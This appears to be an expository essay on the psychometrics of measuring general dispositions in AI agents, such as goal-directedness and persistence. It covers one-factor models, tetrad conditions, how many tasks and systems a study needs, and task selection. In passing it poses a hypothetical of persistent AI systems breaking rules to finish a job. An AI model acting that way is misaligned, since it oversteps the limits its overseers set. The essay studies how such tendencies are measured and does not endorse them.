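# Whether small task batteries can confirm or reject a general disposition factor in AI agents

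## What a general disposition factor is and what data bear on it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the state of an environment, takes an action and reads the result. Researchers often want to describe agents as psychologists describe people, by traits that hold steady across situations, such as persistence after setbacks or willingness to gamble. A common way to look for such a trait is to give several AI systems the same few tasks and compare their scores. For example, if eight systems are given four tasks, and those that do well on one task also do well on the other three, the researcher may conclude that the systems differ in some general trait, such as goal-directedness. If no such pattern appears, the researcher may conclude that no general trait exists and that behaviour is specific to each task.

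Either conclusion could be right. But four tasks and eight systems are not many, and such data may well support neither. (A "system" here is an AI model, or a model together with its scaffold, the program around it that lets it use tools and keep going for many steps. The "battery" is the set of tasks that every system attempts.)

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises, as distinct from the ability to do so. Nearly any applicant for a job serving customers can be polite in an interview, but the employer cares more about whether they will be polite months later, when nobody is watching. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, take the courtesy example from the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who wrote that tests of typical performance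 investigate "not what the person can do but what he does".

Language models show the same gap between having an ability and using it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a simulated world of blocks, where each measurement of a block's height has random error and a model can measure as often as it likes. Most models did reasonably well when the whole task was to estimate one block's height. When measuring was only the first step towards building a tower, every model took fewer measurements, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them.

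Everitt and colleagues accordingly define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and they score it so as to take ability out:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random actions}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{result of random actions}}$$

They estimate the "full use" term by testing each component skill alone and simulating what a system with those skills could achieve. In a made-up example, random stacking gives a 15 cm tower, full use of the system's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the system builds a 16 cm tower, so it scores 1/2. A system with weak skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

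AI researchers usually call a disposition a "propensity". Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish what a subject can do from what it tends to do, as Cronbach did. Philosophers use "disposition" more loosely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists "ability" and "capacity" among its near-synonyms. A fragile glass in good packing material does not break when struck, but on one common view it is still fragile and the packing only masks the disposition. A task can mask a disposition too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of an agent navigating a grid, notes that consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not a lack of goal-directed behaviour. One low score on one task is therefore weak evidence about a disposition. Researchers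 infer a disposition, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) puts it, from patterns of behaviour across prompts, contexts and task demands.

### Systems, tasks and runs

The data for such an inference form a table with one row per system and one column per task. AI systems behave somewhat differently each time they run, so each cell holds an average over repeated runs. Here is an invented example with five systems, four tasks and 30 runs per cell, scored from 0 to 1.

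| System | Gather information | Make a plan | Carry it out | Retry after a setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The study has 600 runs, with 30 for each combination of 5 systems and 4 tasks. More runs per combination would make each measurement more precise, and more tasks would widen the range of behaviour that the battery covers. Only more systems would add rows to the data table, because each row is one system.

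The number of rows matters because the evidence for a general trait lies in the inter-task correlation, which is the correlation across systems between scores on two tasks. In the table, gathering information correlates at 0.78 with making a plan and at 0.28 with carrying out a plan. The four tasks make six pairs, whose correlations range from 0.28 to 0.84 with a mean of 0.52. Each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of scores, one per system, and adding runs to each cell would not increase that number.

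### The one-factor model

A general disposition factor is a single unobserved variable that differs between AI systems and raises or lowers their scores on every task in a domain. If every system were equally persistent, persistence would be real but would produce no correlations between task scores. A table like the one above can therefore detect only traits on which systems differ.

The one-factor model turns the definition into an equation. First standardize the scores, so that each task has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across systems. Then, for task *i*,

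$$X_i = \lambda_i F + \varepsilon_i$$

A system's score on task *i* equals the loading λ*ᵢ* times the factor *F*, plus a task-specific part ε*ᵢ*. *F* is the system's position on the factor. The loading is the correlation between the score on task *i* and the factor. The task-specific part is everything else that affects the score on that task, including luck. Psychometricians call such a score an indicator of the factor. UCLA's statistics seminar on the subject describes the model as essentially a linear regression whose main predictor is unobserved.

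The equation alone would fit anything. The content is in the assumptions, which *Factor Analysis* (2013), a chapter of lecture notes on Carnegie Mellon University's statistics site, sets out: the task-specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor, and they are uncorrelated with each other. (The factor also has mean 0 and variance 1, but that is only a choice of scale.) With standardized scores, the correlation between tasks *i* and *j* is the expected value of their product:

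$$r_{ij} = E[(\lambda_i F + \varepsilon_i)(\lambda_j F + \varepsilon_j)] = \lambda_i\lambda_j E[F^2] + \lambda_i E[F\varepsilon_j] + \lambda_j E[F\varepsilon_i] + E[\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j]$$

The last three terms are zero by assumption and *E*[*F*²] is 1, which leaves

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Two tasks that each load 0.7 on the factor correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Two tasks that each load 0.5 correlate at 0.25, and a task that loads 0.7 correlates at 0.35 with one that loads 0.5. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* builds a correlation table this way from six loadings, 0.9 down to 0.4. In that table, the two strongest indicators correlate at 0.72 and the two weakest at 0.20.

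These correlations are lower than many people expect. At a loading of 0.7, the factor accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variance in a task's scores, and the other 51% is specific to the task. At a loading of 0.5, the factor accounts for 25%. So even if a general disposition exists and the tasks are decent indicators of it, the correlations between task scores would be perhaps 0.25 to 0.5.

The model also assumes that a score rises in a straight line as the factor increases (or falls in one, if the loading is negative). That suits abilities better than dispositions. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that too much of a tendency can hurt as much as too little. One of their items offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with probability 50% or $500 with probability 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is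 best on average, and both a very cautious system and a reckless one would miss it. If the score counts correct choices, it rises and then falls as caution increases. Such a score can have zero correlation with one that rises steadily with caution, even though the same trait drives both. Researchers can often avoid this problem by scoring the tendency itself (here, how much risk the system took) rather than success.

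### Three claims that studies run together

"There is a general disposition" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the tasks share some variance, meaning that the correlations between them are not all zero. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) scored several AI models on a range of alignment evaluations, which test whether a system behaves as people would want it to, and found a mean correlation between evaluations of 0.107. It then shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real link between evaluations, and the shuffled means fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The evaluations therefore share some variance, but not much. If one factor were responsible and every evaluation loaded on it equally, each loading would be √0.107, or about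 0.33, and the factor would account for about 11% of the variance in a typical evaluation.

A stronger claim is that one factor accounts for all the sharing. Positive correlations do not establish this. Imagine that tasks 1 and 2 correlate at 0.49, that tasks 3 and 4 do too, and that every correlation across the two pairs is 0.10. All six are positive and their mean is 0.23, but the obvious reading is two factors with a weak link between them. The one-factor model rules this pattern out, because if every correlation is a product of loadings, then

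$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

Both sides of each equality multiply the same four loadings. In the imagined data the first product is 0.24 and the other two are 0.01. (How many tasks it takes before a check like this is possible is a matter of counting equations.)

Charles Spearman, who invented factor analysis in 1904, found that equalities of this sort held fairly well for schoolchildren's grades, and he concluded that a single factor of general intelligence must exist. *Factor Analysis* calls that inference logically fallacious because other models imply the same equalities, so only their failure is decisive, and it refutes the one-factor model. The equalities also broke down when music was among the grades, which Spearman explained by saying that musical ability did not load on general intelligence. Later researchers, using larger and more varied batteries, found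 departures from the equalities too large to attribute to sampling noise.

The strongest claim is that the factor is a disposition and that it extends to tasks outside the battery. Correlations within the battery can't establish this, because they don't identify what *F* measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined a large collection of benchmark results and found that the dominant factor in the scores appears to be a proxy for model size. Developers choose model size and often publish it, so nobody needs a battery to find it. Ability is another likely explanation for *F*. Klehe and Latham tested business students and found that measures of ability and of motivation loaded on two different factors, but the two factors correlated at 0.44. When both vary across subjects, scores that partly reflect ability will produce a factor that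 also partly reflects ability.

The direct evidence about untested tasks comes from prediction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated each system's propensities on one benchmark and showed that the estimates predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Everitt and colleagues had less evidence. Their eight systems ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and they suggest on this basis that goal-directedness is an intrinsic and somewhat task-independent property. They add that establishing this fully would ideally take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. Petrova and Burden (2026), who studied 24 systems and 37 behaviours in *Pressure Reveals Character*, call alignment a unified construct.

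### Present, negligible or undetermined

Each of these claims can receive one of three verdicts. Shared variance, for example, is "present" if the data exclude zero and leave only correlations large enough to matter. It is "absent or negligible" if the data exclude every correlation above a bound the researcher fixed in advance, such as 0.10. It is "undetermined" if the data exclude neither zero nor the correlations that would matter. One study can support different verdicts on different claims, such as "present" for shared variance and "undetermined" for a single factor.

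The most common mistake is to conclude from a non-significant result that a general factor is absent. With five systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the six in the invented table does. A researcher who tested them one at a time would report that no two tasks were significantly related, and could easily write that there was no sign of a general trait, even though the mean correlation is 0.52. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.78 runs from about −0.33 to 0.98 (by the standard Fisher approximation, which is rough with so few systems), a range that includes both zero and a nearly perfect correlation.

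A non-significant correlation between two tasks across eight systems is only weak evidence against a general factor. Suppose that each task loads 0.7 on the factor, so that the true correlation is 0.49, and treat the systems as independent draws from a normal distribution. The correlation in a study of eight systems would then be non-significant roughly three times in four. If the true correlation were zero, it would be non-significant 95% of the time. A non-significant result is thus only about 1.3 times (0.95/0.75) as probable without the factor as with it. Even an observed correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.70 to 0.70, which includes 0.49.

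## How many tasks a factor needs

Two tasks cannot show whether a single factor lies behind the scores of a set of AI systems, and three are barely better, however good the tasks are. A test can reject a statistical model only if some possible data would not fit the model under any choice of its parameters. With two or three tasks, the one-factor model has enough parameters to fit nearly any data.

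### Counting constraints

Suppose every system attempts *p* tasks. The data supply one variance per task and one covariance per pair of tasks (a covariance is a correlation before standardizing), which makes *p*(*p*+1)/2 numbers. The one-factor model has two parameters per task, the loading and the variance of the task-specific part, so 2*p* in all. The degrees of freedom, as Anderson and Gerbing (1984), in *The Effect of Sampling Error on Convergence, Improper Solutions, and Goodness-of-Fit Indices*, define them, are the first number minus the second:

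$$df = \frac{p(p+1)}{2} - 2p = \frac{p(p-3)}{2}$$

They count the equalities that the model imposes on the data and that could turn out false.

| Tasks | Variances and covariances | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

Two tasks give only one correlation, which is not enough to work out two loadings. A correlation of 0.49 could come from loadings of 0.7 and 0.7, or 0.98 and 0.5, and collecting more data on the same two tasks would not show which pair is right. Statisticians say such a model is not identified. With three tasks there are three correlations, just enough to solve for the three loadings, but none are left over to test the model.

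Four tasks are the fewest that leave any equalities to test, and they leave two. A fifth task raises the number to five and lets a researcher throw out a broken task and still have a battery of four. Six tasks leave nine equalities, enough to use a few to model complications, such as two tasks that use the same tool, and test the factor with the rest.

### Why three tasks nearly always fit

Since each correlation is the product of two loadings, three tasks give three equations for three loadings. The University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2015), a set of lecture slides, solves these by multiplying two correlations and dividing by the third:

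$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

Let the correlations be *r*₁₂ = 0.48, *r*₁₃ = 0.42 and *r*₂₃ = 0.56. Then λ₁² is 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, and the same step for the other two tasks gives 0.64 and 0.49. The loadings are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and multiplying them in pairs returns the three correlations exactly. (Turning all three loadings negative would work equally well. That is only a matter of whether one calls the factor persistence or lack of persistence.)

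The fit is perfect, and it would also be perfect with other correlations. If *r*₂₃ were 0.50, the loadings would be 0.63, 0.76 and 0.66 and would again reproduce all three correlations. So when a study reports that one factor fits three tasks perfectly, the fit follows from the algebra and is not evidence about the systems.

Some sets of three correlations have no valid one-factor solution. If *r*₁₂ = *r*₁₃ = 0.7 and *r*₂₃ = 0.3, then λ₁² = 0.49 / 0.3 = 1.63, which makes the loading 1.28, but a loading is a correlation and cannot exceed 1. Equivalently, the task-specific part of task 1 would need a variance of 1 − 1.63 = −0.63, and variances cannot be negative. Psychometricians call an impossible solution of this kind a Heywood case. The correlations themselves are possible, and could easily arise if task 1 draws on two separate traits, task 2 on one of them and task 3 on the other.

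With three tasks, a one-factor model imposes only inequalities on the correlations. The product of all three must be positive, and the product of any two must not exceed the third in absolute value. If the true correlations broke either condition, one factor could not account for them.

In a small study, though, a Heywood case is weak evidence against a general factor. Anderson and Gerbing cite three known causes: sampling error when a task-specific variance is truly close to zero, the absence of any factor model that fits, and a model that is not identified. Only the second would count against the factor. With eight systems, sampling error could easily turn three true correlations of 0.49 into 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, which produces a Heywood case. The invented table of five systems in the previous section also contains one, because the correlations between gathering information, making a plan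 and retrying after a setback give gathering information a squared loading of 1.47.

### What a fourth task adds

With four tasks, there are three ways to calculate the squared loading of task 1, one for each pair of other tasks. If a single factor is responsible, all three must agree:

$$\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{14}}{r_{24}} = \frac{r_{13}\,r_{14}}{r_{34}}$$

Cross-multiplying these gives the two equalities that Spearman checked in schoolchildren's grades, *r*₁₂*r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃*r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄*r*₂₃. They are called tetrad conditions because each involves four tasks, and they are the two degrees of freedom in the table.

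Correlations among four tasks can be inconsistent with a single factor. Suppose a fourth task with a loading of 0.5 is added to the three tasks with loadings of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The model implies that it correlates with them at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35, which makes all three tetrad products 0.168. If tasks 3 and 4 instead correlate at 0.60 and the other correlations match the model, *r*₁₂*r*₃₄ rises to 0.288 while the other two products stay at 0.168. The squared loading of task 1 is then 0.36 when calculated using tasks 2 and 3 or tasks 2 and 4, but 0.21 using tasks 3 and 4, so no set of four loadings reproduces all six correlations.

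Taken at face value, the invented table also fails. Its three products are 0.23, 0.13 and 0.40, and the squared loading for gathering information is 0.46, 0.80 or 1.47, depending on which correlations are used to calculate it. With only five systems, noise can easily produce that much disagreement, so the right verdict on a single factor is "undetermined".

Passing the test can also mean little. If every correlation is zero, every product is zero and the tetrad conditions hold, although there is no factor. They also hold if only one of the four tasks is unrelated to the factor, since each product includes one of that task's correlations. The other three loadings can still be calculated in that case (University of Toronto slides), but they are untested, as they would be with only three tasks. Four tasks therefore test the one-factor model only if all four load on the factor, which is a good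 reason to use five or six.

### Tasks that share components

In the example where the tetrad conditions failed, tasks 3 and 4 correlated more strongly than their loadings could explain. With AI agents the likeliest reason is mundane. Two tasks may use the same tool, the same file format or the same automatic grader, or one may contain the other as a step. A system that handles the file format badly will then score low on both tasks whatever its dispositions. In the terms of the model, the task-specific parts are correlated, and the correlation between the tasks gains an extra term:

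$$r_{34} = \lambda_3\lambda_4 + E[\varepsilon_3\varepsilon_4] = 0.35 + 0.25$$

A researcher who knows that two tasks overlap can add the correlation between their errors to the model as a parameter. This uses one degree of freedom. A model with four tasks still has one left, but a model with three tasks had none to begin with, so it is no longer identified. The usual rule of three indicators therefore has a condition. In *Identification*, a guide to checking whether a model can be estimated, Kenny (2012) calls for at least three indicators "whose errors are uncorrelated with each other".

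Ignoring the overlap does more damage with three tasks than with four, because the fit of a three-task model can't reveal it. Suppose three tasks each load 0.5 on a disposition, so each pair should correlate at 0.25. Tasks 2 and 3 also share a tool, which raises their correlation to 0.60. The formula then gives loadings of 0.32, 0.77 and 0.77. The model fits perfectly, but the factor now largely reflects skill with the tool. Worse, a researcher who saw those loadings would probably conclude that task 1 was the poor indicator and replace it with a task more like the other two.

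It follows that rewording a task ten times does not produce ten indicators. By the formula, ten tasks have 35 degrees of freedom, and a one-factor model may well pass all 35 checks, but the factor it finds will be whatever the ten versions have in common, including everything peculiar to the original task. For the purpose of finding a general disposition they count as roughly one. (Whether even well-separated tasks represent the domain is a question of how the researcher chose them.)

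Researchers also can't safely add correlated task-specific parts until the model fits. Hayduk and Littvay (2012), in *Should researchers use single indicators, best indicators, or multiple indicators*, complain that such terms tend to become "fudge-factors" with no theory behind them. Researchers can avoid this criticism by listing the shared components before looking at the scores.

### Making do with two or three tasks

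Sometimes there are only two usable tasks. Kenny gives two ways to rescue the design, and each replaces missing data with an assumption.

One option is to assume that both tasks have the same loading. Then λ² = *r*₁₂, and a correlation of 0.49 gives a loading of 0.7 for each. But the researcher cannot check this assumption from the data. If the loadings were really 0.9 and 0.3, the correlation would be 0.27, and the researcher would report a loading of 0.52 for both tasks, missing that one is an excellent measure of the factor and the other is nearly useless.

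Assuming equal loadings makes a one-factor model testable with three tasks, because one unknown then has to explain three correlations. But the test covers both assumptions together, one factor and equal loadings. The correlations of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56 fit one factor exactly, yet with enough systems they would fail this test because they aren't equal.

The other rescue borrows information from a second trait. Suppose that tasks 1 and 2 measure persistence, that tasks 3 and 4 measure caution, and that the two factors correlate at φ. A correlation across the two pairs is then the product of two loadings and φ, and

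$$\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2 \cdot \lambda_1\lambda_3\varphi}{\lambda_2\lambda_3\varphi} = \lambda_1^2$$

Task 3 can take the place of the missing third persistence task because φ cancels. In the previous section's example of two separate pairs, the correlations are 0.49 within each pair and 0.10 across them, so every loading is 0.7 and φ is 0.10/0.49, or about 0.20.

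This works only if φ is not zero, because otherwise the formula divides zero by zero. If φ is small, the estimates depend on dividing one small, noisy correlation by another. The method also assumes that the tasks divide into these two pairs, which is part of what a study of a *general* disposition is trying to find out. The one-factor model is the special case in which φ is 1.

### What simulations say about more tasks

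Everything so far would hold even if the correlations were known exactly. To learn how factor models behave when correlations are estimated from a sample, methodologists run simulations. They invent a population in which the model is true, draw thousands of random samples from it and fit the model to each. Most of these simulations involve two or more factors and imitate studies of people, so their results apply only roughly to AI systems.

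Anderson and Gerbing varied the number of indicators per factor from two to four. They needed 43,410 attempts to obtain 27,000 usable solutions. The other attempts either failed to converge or produced a Heywood case, meaning a negative variance estimate. For samples of 50, loadings of 0.6 and factors correlated at 0.3, their failure rates imply that about 20% of samples gave a usable solution with two indicators per factor, 66% with three and 92% with four. Even when the loadings were 0.9 in otherwise identical conditions, 86% of the converged two-indicator solutions were Heywood cases, presumably because the true task-specific variances were so small that a little noise could push the estimates below zero. With three or four indicators at that loading, there were no Heywood cases.

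Marsh and colleagues (1998), in *Is More Ever Too Much*, tested up to twelve indicators per factor, with samples of 50 to 1,000 and 35,000 solutions. At every sample size, more indicators meant more usable solutions and more accurate estimates. More indicators could partly make up for a smaller sample, and vice versa, so the old advice to use fewer indicators in a small study may be backwards. Models that kept all twelve indicators separate also behaved somewhat better than models that averaged them into two, three, four or six composites. This is a reason to be cautious about combining twelve tasks into three scores.

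In *Indicators per Factor in Confirmatory Factor Analysis: More Is Not Always Better*, a 2020 paper from Southern Illinois University, Koran simulated how many subjects a study needs to avoid six separate problems. Koran found that this number does not change linearly with the number of indicators. Adding indicators beyond some point increases the number of subjects needed, and that point depends on the number of factors and on how well the indicators determine them.

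The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Marsh and colleagues had themselves noticed that true models appeared to fit worse as indicators increased. Jackson, Voth and Frey (2013), in *A Note on Sample Size and Solution Propriety*, put numbers on both effects. They looked for the smallest sample that gave a usable solution at least ten times in eleven, and then for the smallest that also kept the chi-square test, the standard test of fit, from rejecting true models much more or less often than the intended 5%. These are their results for models with three factors:

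| Indicators per factor | Loading 0.4: usable solution | Loading 0.4: also a sound fit test | Loading 0.8: usable solution | Loading 0.8: also a sound fit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 200 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 12 | 50 | 200 | 25 | 100 |

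The "usable solution" columns only fall or stay level, as Marsh found, while the columns that add a sound fit test fall and then rise, as Koran found. The columns are uneven because Jackson and colleagues tried only six sample sizes, from 25 to 1,000. In samples of 100 or more, the ordinary chi-square test rejected true three-factor models 2.7% of the time with two indicators per factor and 35.9% of the time with twelve. A correction for model size reduced the 35.9% rate to 5.9%.

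In a study of AI agents, a long battery improves the estimates of the loadings but makes a rejection of the one-factor model hard to trust if the test is uncorrected. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, also needs more systems than tasks, so with eight systems it can handle at most seven tasks.

Simulations of a single factor are closer to this case. *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures* reports that in Wolf and colleagues' simulations with loadings of 0.50, a study needed 190 subjects when the factor had three or four indicators but only 90 when it had six or eight.

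Weak factors are harder still, and they matter here because the average correlation among the alignment evaluations in the previous section corresponds to loadings of about 0.33. In *Reconsidering the Conditions for Conducting Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, Ondé and Alvarado simulated 360,000 samples that included a factor with loadings between 0.15 and 0.35, and they also fitted that factor by itself. In samples of 100 to 200 where the full model had given a usable solution, this separate fit failed 37% of the time with four indicators and 13.5% of the time with seven. Of the four-indicator fits that succeeded, 61% showed no statistically significant correlation between the indicators.

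The usual measures of fit nevertheless looked good on average, and slightly better for the solutions without significant correlations than for the others. A model of correlations fits easily when there are hardly any correlations to explain, which is also the weakness of the tetrad conditions. Ondé and Alvarado suggest at least five indicators and 500 observations for such cases. No study of AI agents will have 500 systems any time soon, and even the smallest samples in these simulations, with 25 observations, are about three times the size of a comparison of eight systems.

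### The case for one to three good tasks

Hayduk and Littvay seem to give the opposite advice. They think one or two indicators of a trait are often enough, three are occasionally helpful, and more are rarely worth adding. They would rather use the extra effort to measure another variable.

Their subject is causal models, in which researchers already have several traits in mind and want to know how one affects another. For example, a researcher might assume that persistence is a real trait and ask whether persistent systems are more likely to break rules to finish a job. A measure of how difficult the job is for each system (a likely confounder) will then usually be more useful than a fifth measure of persistence.

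An indicator's loading can't be estimated from that indicator alone, so Hayduk and Littvay have the researcher assume how much of its variance is error, where "error" means everything in the score other than the intended trait. They recommend halving and doubling the assumed figure to see whether the conclusions change. If a persistence task correlates at 0.40 with rule-breaking and 10% of the task's variance is error, the correlation between rule-breaking and persistence itself is 0.40/√0.90, or 0.42. At 5% error it is 0.41 and at 20% it is 0.45, so the estimate changes little.

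This works for very good indicators, such as those in Hayduk and Littvay's examples, where the figures run from 3% to 10%. It works badly for a task that loads 0.7 on a disposition, because about half the variance is specific to the task. Assuming half that share gives a correlation of 0.46, assuming the full share gives 0.57, and assuming double leaves no variance for the trait. Repeating the task many times does not help much. Repetition averages out luck, but a system that is good at the task for reasons unrelated to persistence will be good at it on every run.

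So the advice suits research on what a trait does once there is reason to believe the trait exists, but not research on whether one general trait lies behind many tasks, because a single-indicator model assumes that such a trait exists. Hayduk and Littvay themselves grant that a good fit with several clustered indicators is evidence that only one variable underlies them.

In one of their examples, Hayduk had measured how close people would let an experimenter approach before feeling uncomfortable, ten times each, by the same procedure and under the same conditions. The ten indicators were about as similar as indicators can be, yet a one-factor model clearly failed to fit. A model in which the preference underlying each measurement influences the next preference did fit. With ten measurements, the one-factor model imposes 35 constraints that the data could violate, but it would have imposed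 none if Hayduk had kept only the best three.

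## Which tasks go into the battery

A researcher who calls a system persistent is usually making a claim about a whole domain, meaning all the tasks on which persistence could show. A battery of five tasks is a sample from that domain, and one factor may fit the sample very well but not fit the remaining tasks.

The tasks in a battery are rarely a random sample of the domain. Researchers tend to use tasks that they already have, that a program can grade, or that came to mind first. Random sampling would require a list of every task in the domain, which nobody has, but researchers can list part of it. For persistence, they could cross four kinds of work (coding, web research, spreadsheets, negotiation) with four kinds of setback (a tool error, a wrong answer, criticism from the user, a long wait) and write a task for each of the 16 combinations. A study with room for eight tasks could then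 draw eight of the 16 at random. Its conclusions would apply only to those 16 combinations, but readers would know which kinds of task they cover.

Some tasks that seem to involve the trait aren't worth listing. The philosopher John Doris, in *Character and Consistency*, notes that gregarious behaviour is poor evidence of extraversion in a situation where almost everyone is gregarious. He calls a situation "diagnostic" if it is unfavourable enough to the behaviour that a person's disposition better explains the behaviour when it appears. A battery for AI systems needs diagnostic tasks too. If all eight systems in a study always retry after a tool error, their scores on that task don't vary and can't correlate with their scores on any other task.

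### How the choice of tasks can decide the verdict

If tasks of the same kind correlate at 0.60 across systems and tasks of different kinds correlate at 0.10, a researcher who happens to pick four tasks of one kind will find a mean correlation of about 0.60. That corresponds to loadings of 0.77, and the researcher will report a strong general factor. Another researcher who picks one task from each of four kinds will find correlations of about 0.10 and loadings of 0.32. Both have measured the same systems in the same domain correctly, and their results differ because they chose different tasks.

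A similar problem arose in research on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Paap and Sawi (2014), in *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning*, compiled correlations from earlier studies. "Span" tasks, which make people store items while processing others, had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. Their correlations with "updating" tasks, which make people keep replacing old information with new, were only 0.22 to 0.41, although one might expect both sets to measure the same thing. A battery of span tasks alone would make working memory look much more unified than a mixed battery would.

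Overlap between tasks can produce a general factor even when no component is common to all of them. Suppose there are six independent skills, each of four tasks draws equally on three of them, and any two tasks share exactly one skill. Every pair of tasks then correlates at 1/3. The tetrad conditions hold exactly, and a one-factor model fits perfectly with loadings of 0.58, even though each skill is used in only two tasks.

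Godfrey Thomson raised an objection of this kind to Spearman's general intelligence in 1916. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, defend a modern version, in which intelligence tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes and no single process is necessary for every item. They argue that intelligence is best measured with a diverse battery. A study of agents can also include pairs of tasks that share no known tool, format or skill, and examine the correlations for those pairs separately.

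Bad measurement has the opposite effect and hides a factor. If two tasks would correlate at 0.49 with perfect measurement, the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = 0.49 \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

where a task's reliability is the correlation between its scores on two separate administrations. With reliabilities of 0.5, the observed correlation falls to about 0.25. Differences in format do similar damage. If one task is multiple choice and another requires the system to operate a browser, each score partly reflects how well the system copes with that format, and this dilutes whatever the two tasks share.

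Scores that subtract one condition from another are especially prone to low reliability. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of words, and the usual score is how much slower they are when the word spells a different colour. Suppose response times in each condition have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80 with each other. If both conditions vary equally across people, the reliability of the difference is (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.50, because subtraction removes most of the stable variation between people but leaves the noise from both conditions. A score for how much more often an AI system breaks rules under pressure than without it has the same weakness.

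Even nearly identical tasks can look unrelated when researchers score them this way. Paap and Sawi describe a study in which 49 people did four variants of the Stroop task. The six correlations between variants ranged from −0.13 to 0.22, and none was significant. Another study, with 504 children, found a significant correlation of 0.14 between the standard task and a version with numbers. The two results are compatible, since a true correlation of 0.14 could easily produce correlations from −0.13 to 0.22 in samples of 49.

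### Adding up weak indicators

A trait can predict well in aggregate even when single tasks correlate weakly with each other, because adding up the task scores accumulates what the tasks share, while the task-specific parts partly cancel.

Take *k* tasks with standardized scores and a mean inter-task correlation of *r*. Their sum has variance *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, one unit for each task plus *r* for each ordered pair. Now imagine a second battery of *k* different tasks from the same domain, with the same mean correlation both within it and across the two batteries. The covariance between the two sums is *k*²*r*. Dividing this by the variance gives the correlation between the sums, which is the reliability of the battery as a sample of the domain:

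$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a battery's total score from the number of tasks and the average correlation between them, *r*. With *r* = 0.2, four tasks give a reliability of 0.8/1.6 = 0.50, and sixteen give 3.2/4 = 0.80. If *r* is only 0.1, reaching 0.80 takes 36 tasks.

| Mean inter-task correlation | 4 tasks | 8 tasks | 16 tasks | 36 tasks |
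|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The alignment evaluations in the first section had a mean correlation of 0.107. If other evaluations from the same domain correlated equally weakly, a battery of 34 would still reach a reliability of 0.80. Someone who looked at only four of these evaluations would see correlations scattered around 0.1 and could easily conclude that they had no general factor in common.

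A reliable total predicts other totals much better than it predicts single tasks. The correlation between the sum of *k* tasks and one new task is the square root of the product of *r* and the sum's reliability. For 16 tasks with *r* = 0.2, that is √(0.2 × 0.80) = 0.40, and adding more tasks could not raise it above √0.2, or about 0.45. How well a disposition predicts behaviour therefore depends on whether the target is the next task or the average of the next fifty.

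High reliability is evidence of a general disposition only if the tasks are a fair sample of the domain. The reliability formula takes the correlation between tasks as known, whatever its cause. Four tasks in two pairs, correlating at 0.49 within pairs and 0.10 across them, have a reliability of 0.54, the same as four tasks that all correlate at 0.23. Ten rewordings of one task that correlate at 0.8 have a reliability of 0.98, but the second battery in the derivation would then have to be ten more rewordings of that task.

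### Honesty in schoolchildren

Psychologists have argued about this since *Studies in Deceit* (Hartshorne and May, 1928) tested the honesty of nearly 11,000 schoolchildren by giving them chances to cheat, lie or steal when they thought nobody would know. The average correlation usually quoted between the nine kinds of test is about 0.23. Doris reports that Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

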